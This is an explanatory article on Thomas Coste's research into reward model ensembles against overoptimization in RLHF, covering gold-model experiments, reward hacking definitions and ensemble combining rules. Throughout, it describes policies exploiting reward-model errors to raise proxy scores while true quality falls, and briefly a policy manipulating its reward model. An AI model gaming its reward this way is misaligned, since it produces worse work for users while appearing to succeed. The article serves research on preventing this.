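# Thomas Coste on reward model ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF

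## Thomas Coste's research and the problem of overoptimized rewards

Thomas Coste is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on how language models learn from human judgments and, more recently, on agents that operate smartphones. He is the lead author of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), written with Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to follow instructions. In RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model's predictions contain errors, enough optimization makes the answers worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste and his co-authors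 claim that most of this problem can be removed by using an ensemble, meaning several reward models whose scores for the same answer are combined cautiously.

Coste, Anwar and Krueger did this work at the University of Cambridge, and Kirk was at University College London. They presented a first version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and the full paper at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in 2024. Krueger's page at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab lists "reward modeling and reward gaming" first among his particular interests. He has since moved to the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he works there on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

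Coste's other papers come from Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory. *Pangu-Agent* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2023), on which he was fourth author, describes a framework that adds explicit reasoning steps to language-model agents and lets developers fine-tune them. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), on which he was third author, returns to reward models and proposes a different method for estimating their uncertainty. The other two papers, on which he shared first authorship, concern controlling phone apps. *Lightweight Neural App Control* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2024) pairs a small network that chooses taps and scrolls with a larger one that writes text when an action needs it. *AppVLM* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that came within four percentage points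 of the best GPT-4o agent tested on a set of Android tasks.

*Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025), his latest phone paper, notes that RLHF restrains the language model to stop it from exploiting the reward model, and argues that this is less of a concern when an agent can only issue actions in a fixed format. The concern is also smaller in the paper's setting because the reward comes from checking the state of the phone rather than from a learned model of human preferences. Coste appears to have published no essays or posts on AI risk, so his public position is what he argues in these papers.

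### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which developers train on example answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the outputs. The policy then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and annotators mark the better answer in each pair. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It is usually also a pretrained language model, but with the layer that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Finally, developers either train the policy to produce higher-scoring answers or select the highest-scoring answers from those it generates.

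Annotators give choices and the reward model has to give scores, so something must connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues write as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

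The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling (BoN), which does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Raising $n$ increases the optimization pressure.

To say how much pressure, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. For each answer it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and it averages this over the answers that the optimized policy gives. The unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy sits at zero. For BoN there is a formula:

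$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{BoN}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A thousand samples come to about 6 nats and sixty thousand to about 10, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples as the one before. Yang and colleagues note that later work showed the widely used formula behind these figures to be only an upper bound.

The other common method does change the weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in many small steps toward higher reward. Left alone it can travel a long way, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score $R$. Coste and colleagues write the penalized reward for an answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ as

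$$R^{\mathrm{PPO}}(q,a) = R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{PPO}}(a \mid q)}{\pi^{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid q)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An answer that the new policy gives ten times as often as the starting policy loses about $2.3\beta$ points. The average deduction over the new policy's answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

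### Goodhart's law and the gold reward model

Yang and colleagues show an answer from a policy that had trained too long against its reward model. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy named no company and kept repeating that companies should ensure compliance, integrity and quality, until its sentences were no longer grammatical. The reward model used in training scored the answer 7.1, while a much larger reward model scored it −0.9.

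This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People had reported such cases in RLHF for years before anyone measured the effect properly, because plotting true quality against optimization pressure takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model. Working at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 family, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

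The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the gold score of the starting policy to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) Roughly, $\alpha$ governs the early climb and $\beta$ the decline. The BoN curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak's distance and its height. The reinforcement learning curve bends over more slowly and loses its whole gain at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Its slope at the origin is infinite,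 so Gao and colleagues doubt it for very small movements. The BoN curve is better supported than most fitted curves, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only afterwards ran the experiment out to 60,000, where the prediction held up.

Larger proxies did better. With BoN, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. With reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every size, and larger proxies improved only through a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak further out. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026),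 which treats Gao's 2022 paper as its closest empirical antecedent, notes that the earlier work did not find an explicit law for the amount of data.

Two of Gao's other results are relevant to Coste's later work. The KL penalty had no benefit over stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, which matters because Coste's best PPO results include a small KL penalty. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than BoN for the same amount of optimization. A distance of 10 nats therefore represents a different amount of optimization for each method, so their curves cannot be compared directly.

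Why should the gold score fall, when it might merely lag behind the proxy? Suppose first that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Picking the highest proxy scores then partly picks lucky noise, and for well-behaved noise each extra proxy point brings only a fraction of a gold point:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

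If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind reduces the real gain but never reverses it, so it can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, after a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Optimization pushes the answers outside the range of the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned stop holding. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, well past the point where more length helps.

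Every later study built on this design shares its limits. The gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues concede that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human judges. The design also cannot capture cases where annotators' choices differ from what they actually want. Gao and colleagues set aside the possibility of a policy actively manipulating its reward model, reasoning that their models were too weak to do so, and advised against extrapolating the curves to models that could.

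### Reward hacking

Overoptimization belongs to a wider family of failures known as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated reward by exploiting the errors in it. A familiar case is the boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items and ignored the course. Krueger had helped give the idea a formal definition two years before the ensemble paper reached ICLR. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

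$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure and is a loss by the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower in truth. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores small differences in value between rooms can also go wrong. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 does no harm. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the other two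 rooms above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same expected value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards increase in different directions, some change in visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and that change is always available when policies can vary continuously. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, according to the corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

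A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its situation is closer to the discouraging case. Still, a proxy counts as hackable if a bad step exists, whether or not training will take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization. Gao's curves are relevant to that question because optimizing a flawed proxy does help in the early part of each one.

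*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), who consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. They call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the starting policy is the reference, the threshold is zero on Gao's scale. A run that ends below its peak but above zero has overoptimized and contains the pair of policies that Skalse's definition requires, but it has not fallen below Laidlaw's threshold.

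### The case for a cheaper remedy

Gao's results already suggested remedies for overoptimization, but all of them are expensive. Collecting more preference data requires more annotators, as does gathering new judgments and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. By Gao's formula, and under some simplifying assumptions, $k$ rounds of this retraining would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. A larger reward model needs no new labels, but reward models are initialized from pretrained language models, so Coste and colleagues object that a larger one would require much more pretraining, which is costly and sometimes infeasible.

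Their alternative was to fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and they report that the benefit adds to what larger reward models and more data provide. The approach saves the most compute for a developer whose reward model already starts from the largest pretrained model available. Someone who can download a larger one has less to gain. An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since five reward models must score every answer instead of one.

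## How the gold-reward experiment was built from open models

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's closed models, so outsiders could not rerun their experiment. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it from public models and data, changing the design only by adding errors to some of the preference labels.

The instructions come from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating research on human feedback. It contains 52,000 of them, each with an example answer generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The policy and the proxy reward models start from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. The gold reward model is AlpacaFarm's own and has 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues, who reused it, describe it as a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the human preferences collected for AlpacaFarm. These preferences are the only human judgments the experiment uses directly.

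### From instructions to labelled pairs

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 of the example answers, which produces a policy that can follow instructions. Pythia models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters get the same training before a scoring layer replaces their word-predicting layer, turning them into proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the experiments use the 44M proxy, which is about 160 times smaller than the gold model. The gap is meant to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. The 1.3B proxy is only about five times smaller than the gold model.

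Next, the fine-tuned policy generates two answers of up to 256 tokens each for every instruction. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer is labeled as preferred. The proxies are trained only on these labels, without the gold scores.

Gao and colleagues stopped there. But human annotators agree with each other only about 60–75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues made a second version of the dataset in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random. How realistic is that rate? If two annotators each err independently on a quarter of the pairs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

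$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

An agreement rate of 62.5% falls near the bottom of the reported range. Flipping only about 15% of the labels would give a rate of 75%. The noisy condition is therefore a fairly pessimistic, though not absurd, version of real annotation.

### Five proxies that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues train each proxy for five passes over all 46,000 prompts. The trained proxies pick the preferred answer in 60–75% of the validation pairs. For an ensemble, Coste and colleagues repeat this training with five random seeds. According to the documentation of their code, *llm_optimization*, the seed controls the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data.

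Coste and his coauthors trained every ensemble member on the same data. Giving each member a different part would have made the ensemble more varied, but they decided against it because a reward model trained on less data has a higher validation loss and performs worse. The five members share the same pretrained weights, example answers and preference labels, including the flipped ones.

The seed still makes a difference. Among the 44M proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trained five reward models and kept the one with the lowest validation loss could therefore end up with an exploitable one.

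### Measuring best-of-n sampling

To measure BoN, Coste and colleagues drew one large pool of $N$ answers for each prompt. For each value of $n$, they took the answer with the highest proxy score in every possible subset of size $n$ and averaged the gold scores of those answers, using an estimator that OpenAI researchers had introduced for an earlier model, WebGPT. The more obvious method, drawing a new set of $n$ answers for every value of $n$ and recording only the top answer's gold score, would require a great many answers and waste nearly all of them.

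This sounds expensive but takes only a sort. Put the answers in ascending order of proxy score. Answer $i$ wins a subset exactly when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so the expected gold score is

$$R_n^{\mathrm{gold}} = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R^{\mathrm{gold}}(a_i)$$

Suppose there are three answers and that, in order of proxy score, their gold scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. For $n = 2$ there are three possible pairs. The middle answer wins one of them and the top answer wins two, which gives

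$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) = 0.6$$

For $n = 1$ the estimate is the average, 0.5, and for $n = 3$ it is the gold score of the top answer, also 0.5. These three answers therefore produce a small overoptimization curve, in which the estimated gold score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and falls back to 0.5 while the proxy score only goes up.

The real pool had 12,600 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues evaluated $n$ up to 12,500. At $n = 12,500$, averaging over subsets does very little because the top answer is in more than 99% of them. The estimate for a single prompt therefore depends almost entirely on one answer, and its precision comes from averaging over the 1,000 prompts.

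By the standard formula, sampling 12,500 answers corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers. As the number of samples increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, which is its value when selection always returns the better answer.

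The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the sample. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 12{,}500$, this bound falls below one nat only if every answer has a probability below about one in 300 million. Long, open-ended answers can easily be that rare, but AlpacaFarm also has prompts such as one asking which shape has five sides and five angles, and the policy will repeat answers to those. The 8.4 nats are therefore best read as an upper bound. Comparisons between reward models are still valid because each model is applied to the same answers at the same $n$.

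Generating the answers and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Extending the experiment to 60,000 samples, as Gao and colleagues did, would have taken nearly five times as much computing to add another 1.6 nats.

### Measuring PPO

In the PPO runs, the policy trained for 3,000 steps against one proxy or an ensemble. Runs with the largest proxies went on to 6,000 steps because the policy changed more slowly. The gold model was not used in training. It scored saved answers afterwards, which also meant the developer didn't have to keep a 7B model in memory during the run.

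There is no formula for the KL divergence here, so it has to come from samples. The direct way is to average the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over some sampled answers, but individual answers can contribute negative amounts. An answer that the new policy gives half as often as the starting policy counts as −0.69, and the average over a small sample can itself be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. Coste and colleagues therefore used an estimator proposed by John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors:

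$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\mathrm{PPO}}}\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{PPO}}(a \mid q)}{\pi^{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid q)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The same answer now counts as +0.24. While the two policies are similar, half the average square is very close to the true divergence and fluctuates less from sample to sample.

The estimator can be badly off at larger divergences. If the log-ratios of whole answers were normally distributed, a true divergence of $D$ would be estimated as $D + D^2/2$, so 0.1 nats would become 0.105, but 10 nats would become 60. Applying the estimator to each token and summing the results would shrink this error, but Coste and colleagues do not specify which method they used. Their PPO plots run to 150 on this scale. It is safer to use these values to compare PPO runs with each other than to treat them as literal distances.

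### Reproducing Gao's curves

The new setup reproduces the overoptimization seen in the old one. With BoN, the gold score changed with larger proxies and more preference data much as Gao and colleagues had found. With PPO, overoptimization grew as training went on. Coste and colleagues call this a qualitative reproduction, and they compare the shapes of the curves, not Gao's fitted coefficients. Still, the models came from different families and the data from a different source, so the effect is evidently not specific to OpenAI's models.

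Coste and colleagues found BoN overoptimization difficult to observe with clean labels, so they used the noisy ones. A likely reason is that with clean labels the gold score peaks beyond 8.4 nats, the furthest they could optimize, so the experiment recorded only its rise. Noisy labels produce a worse proxy, for which the gold score peaks sooner.

Label noise also mattered a good deal in later experiments. For *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained new proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 examples and tested them on Coste's stored answers. Some proxies overoptimized without any label noise, but the effect was stronger when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In a few cases the gold score fell from the start. A PPO experiment in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) had a similar outcome with a 3B proxy and a different gold model. The gold score declined late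 in training when 30% of the labels were flipped, but kept improving with clean labels. The clean-label BoN runs are therefore a weak test of any remedy for overoptimization, because less of it occurs in them.

### Strengths and limits of a synthetic gold reward

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as truth, including its errors. If the gold model gives high scores to confident, detailed prose regardless of accuracy, a policy that produces such prose will appear to have improved. Coste and colleagues judge the sample answers from policies that used cautious ensembles to be strong, and they are strong compared with the repetitive answers from single reward models. But the samples also give some reason to worry about accuracy. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, four of these policies named Seattle-Tacoma but placed it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles away, and at most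 one of those distances can be right.

Gao's worry about correlated reward models arguably applies less to the open version. Gao's gold model and proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, whereas the open version uses a LLaMA gold model and Pythia proxies, which are less likely to share mistakes from pretraining.

Flipping labels at random is a crude imitation of human disagreement, because annotators disagree mostly about close calls, while random flips are just as likely to affect obvious pairs. Gao and colleagues had tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, which would concentrate the errors on close pairs, but they got noisier results and dropped the idea.

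Random errors cancel out. With a quarter of the 46,000 labels flipped, 34,500 still favour the answer with the higher gold score and 11,500 favour the other, so with enough data a proxy would learn the same ranking as it would from clean labels. But if most annotators share a bias, such as preferring longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, the majority label is wrong, and more labels only reinforce the reward model's mistake. The experiment includes no shared bias, so it cannot test whether an ensemble would help with one.

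The experiment also simplifies RLHF by using preference labels only for answers from the starting policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) call it an important disadvantage to collect preferences only once. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains when developers retrain the reward model during policy training.

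The BoN data contain about 12.5 million answers. A person who judged one every ten seconds would need some 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, and would not always judge the same answer the same way. The gold model gives the same answer the same score every time. So when two reward models are used to choose from the same pool and one ends up with a higher gold score, the difference can't come from a change of judges or of answers. This makes the design well suited to comparing methods under identical conditions, but much less suited to predicting how large a gain human users would notice.

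Coste and colleagues released the pool of answers with their code, fine-tuned models and labelled pairs, so anyone with a new reward model can score the stored answers and plot a gold curve without generating new ones. The 2025 work on inference-time reward hacking built on this release, as did Wolf and colleagues, who started their smaller proxies from Coste's 70M checkpoint and used the same gold model.

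Later papers have kept the general design but used different models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a 70B gold model with proxies of up to 4B parameters, and samples up to 8,192 answers per prompt. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32B gold evaluator trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, which relabels pairs of stories to train proxies of 0.6B to 14B parameters.

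## Three ways of combining reward models and what they achieved

Once five proxies have scored the same answer, the developer needs a rule that turns the five numbers into one reward. Coste and colleagues tested three, all borrowed from earlier work on optimization and reinforcement learning. Mean optimization averages the scores of the $k$ members:

$$R_{\mu}(q,a) = \frac{R_1(q,a) + \cdots + R_k(q,a)}{k}$$

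Worst-case optimization (WCO) takes the lowest score:

$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts from the mean a multiple, $\lambda$, of the variance among the members:

$$R_{\mathrm{UWO}}(q,a) = R_{\mu}(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(q,a) - R_{\mu}(q,a)\big)^2$$

Suppose the members score answer A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. Mean optimization ranks B higher, by 2.4 to 2.0, because of a single high score. WCO ranks A higher, by 1.9 to 1.0. The variances are 0.004 for A and 7.84 for B, so UWO with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 1.998 and −1.52 and also ranks A higher, as it would with any $\lambda$ above about 0.05.

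The two cautious rules penalize disagreement very differently. WCO subtracts 0.1 points from A's mean and 1.4 from B's, while UWO subtracts 0.002 and 3.92. Because variance is in squared units, UWO barely penalizes small disagreements and heavily penalizes large ones. B's UWO reward of −1.52 is lower than any of its five scores, and if the fifth member's score rose from 8 to 9, that reward would fall by another whole point. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty. WCO has no parameter to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as its major advantage, though they concede that being so cautious can reduce performance.

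### What the minimum guarantees

Coste and colleagues argue that as long as one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward, optimizing the minimum score, as worst-case optimization (WCO) does, won't lead to overoptimization. The first step is sound. If an answer's true reward is 3 and some member scores it at 3 or less, the minimum is at most 3. If this holds for every answer, no answer's WCO score exceeds its true reward, so a worthless answer can't get a high score.

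But a lower bound can still rank answers wrongly. Suppose answer C has a true reward of 5 but a lowest score of 1, because one member badly underrates it, while answer D has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 3. Neither lowest score exceeds the true reward, yet WCO picks D. If a policy moved from C to D, its WCO score would rise from 1 to 3 while its true reward fell from 5 to 3, which is overoptimization by the usual definition. So the lower bound limits how bad the chosen answer can be, but experiments are needed to show whether the gold score keeps rising.

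### The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores

The argument also assumes that the members' scores share a scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure. The training uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt without fitting the preferences any worse. This is harmless for best-of-n sampling with a single model because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*, a shift shared by every answer to a prompt does not change their ranking.

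The constant added to a reward model's scores for a prompt matters when several models are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if members have different constants, the minimum and the median of their scores are "meaningless." Subtracting 7 from both of the fifth member's scores in the example above still leaves B six points ahead of A, so that member fits the preference data exactly as well as before. A's scores are now 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −5.0, and B's are all 1. WCO switches to B, by 1 to −5, and so does UWO, by 1 to −3.32, although four of the five members still rank A higher. Mean optimization is unaffected, because both answers lose 1.4 points and B stays 0.4 ahead. If the constants differ widely enough, WCO ranks the answers by the scores of whichever member has the lowest constant for the prompt.

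Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a small penalty to the training objective. Written as a loss to be minimized, it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

averaged over the preference pairs, with $\eta$ a small positive number. The extra term pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Two answers scored 7 and 5 can keep their two-point gap and move to 1 and −1, where the penalty vanishes.

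Other methods fix the constant by comparing each reward model's scores with its own scores for other answers. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) measures each model's scores relative to those for a baseline policy's answers, then looks for the worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average score over other answers to the same prompt, then takes a minimum much like Coste's.

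Coste and colleagues describe no such correction. Their formulas use the raw scores, and the documentation of *llm_optimization* lists settings for the combining rule and for $\lambda$ but none for normalizing scores. The reward training builds on code from the Open-Assistant project, so an inherited default might still have kept the scores near zero. Even if it didn't, the constants probably did limited damage. If they had dominated, WCO would have behaved much like a single reward model, but it did clearly better. The variance among members, which would include any difference in constants, also started small when the labels were clean. It started much higher with noisy labels, so the constants are harder to rule out in that case.

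Eisenstein and colleagues corrected the constants and still found that taking the minimum worked less well overall than their other ways of combining scores.

### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one principle. They treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution, which an ensemble approximates by giving each member's score equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who may shift weight toward the low scores in order to reduce the expected reward, but who pays $\beta$ points for every nat of KL divergence from the original weights. The adversary's best choice is to weight each score $R_i$ in proportion to $e^{-R_i/\beta}$, which leaves the policy with a reward of

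$$\tilde{R} = -\beta \log \frac{e^{-R_1/\beta} + \cdots + e^{-R_k/\beta}}{k}$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't shift any weight and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives WCO. If the distribution is Gaussian, it gives the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The derivation also explains B's reward of −1.52. With $\beta = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact formula gives B a reward of 1.22. The adversary gives the 8 almost no weight, which incurs a penalty of about 0.22 points. UWO goes far lower because a Gaussian with B's variance would extend well below 1, the lowest member score. Hahami and colleagues observe that no distribution over the members' actual scores can justify a reward below the lowest of them.

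Even so, they recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution well. Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error they put at about 71%, so the penalty that UWO subtracts is very noisy.

Their proposal for setting $\lambda$ is less convincing. They suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as $\beta$, which would leave nothing to tune. But that coefficient was 0.01 in Coste's best PPO runs, which would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, while Coste's experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 50$, answer B would score about −390. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. They also use Bayesian reasoning without an adversary to derive the same formula with the opposite sign, so that uncertainty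 raises the reward. Uncertainty about a reward therefore justifies lowering it only if the policy is expected to exploit errors.

### Best-of-n results

With 44M proxies and $n = 12{,}500$, all three rules chose answers with higher gold scores than the average single reward model. Coste and colleagues reported gains of up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped, although their abstract gives the top figure as 70%. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either condition, but mean optimization overoptimized with noisy labels. Averaging only divides one member's error by five, so an answer that one member overrates by 10 points still gains 2.

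These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every gold score were one point higher, the same improvement would be 21%. The percentages also compare scores at the end of the curve, after single models that overoptimize have fallen from their peaks. The gain would be smaller against a single model stopped at its peak, though finding that peak requires a gold model or human judges.

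Win rates don't depend on where the gold score's zero is set. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the gold score of the ensemble's answer with that of each single reward model's answer and recorded how often the ensemble's answer scored higher. A rate of 50% would mean no advantage.

| Method | Proxy size | Flipped labels | Mean | WCO | UWO ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
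| BoN | 44M | none | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| BoN | 7M | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| BoN | 44M | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| BoN | 1.3B | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 44M | none | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 7M | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 44M | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO | 1.3B | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain and UWO's 58.2% win rate describe the same experiment, though the win rate seems much more modest. Both figures can be right because a win rate ignores the size of each win. This could happen if the ensemble's answer were only slightly more likely to be better on most prompts, but avoided some very bad answers that the single models chose.

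The table also shows how much of the benefit comes from having five reward models and how much comes from combining them cautiously. In BoN with 44M proxies and noisy labels, plain averaging wins 57.8% of the time, and the cautious methods add at most half a point. With 1.3B proxies, the mean beats WCO. By this measure, most of the BoN advantage comes from averaging. In PPO with 7M proxies, by contrast, the mean barely beats a single model, at 50.8%, while UWO reaches 59.0%. With 1.3B proxies, the gap between them is about seven points.

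One reason may be that BoN only selects from the starting policy's answers. An error in one ensemble member that rarely appears in those answers can become common during PPO.

### PPO results and the KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it, and they ended with higher gold scores than the mean or a single reward model. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the remaining overoptimization without notably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this greatly reduced performance. In the main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the coefficient that produced its best final gold score. For single models this was also 0.01, even though they still overoptimized at that setting, so their policies did better with some overoptimization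 than with a penalty large enough to prevent it.

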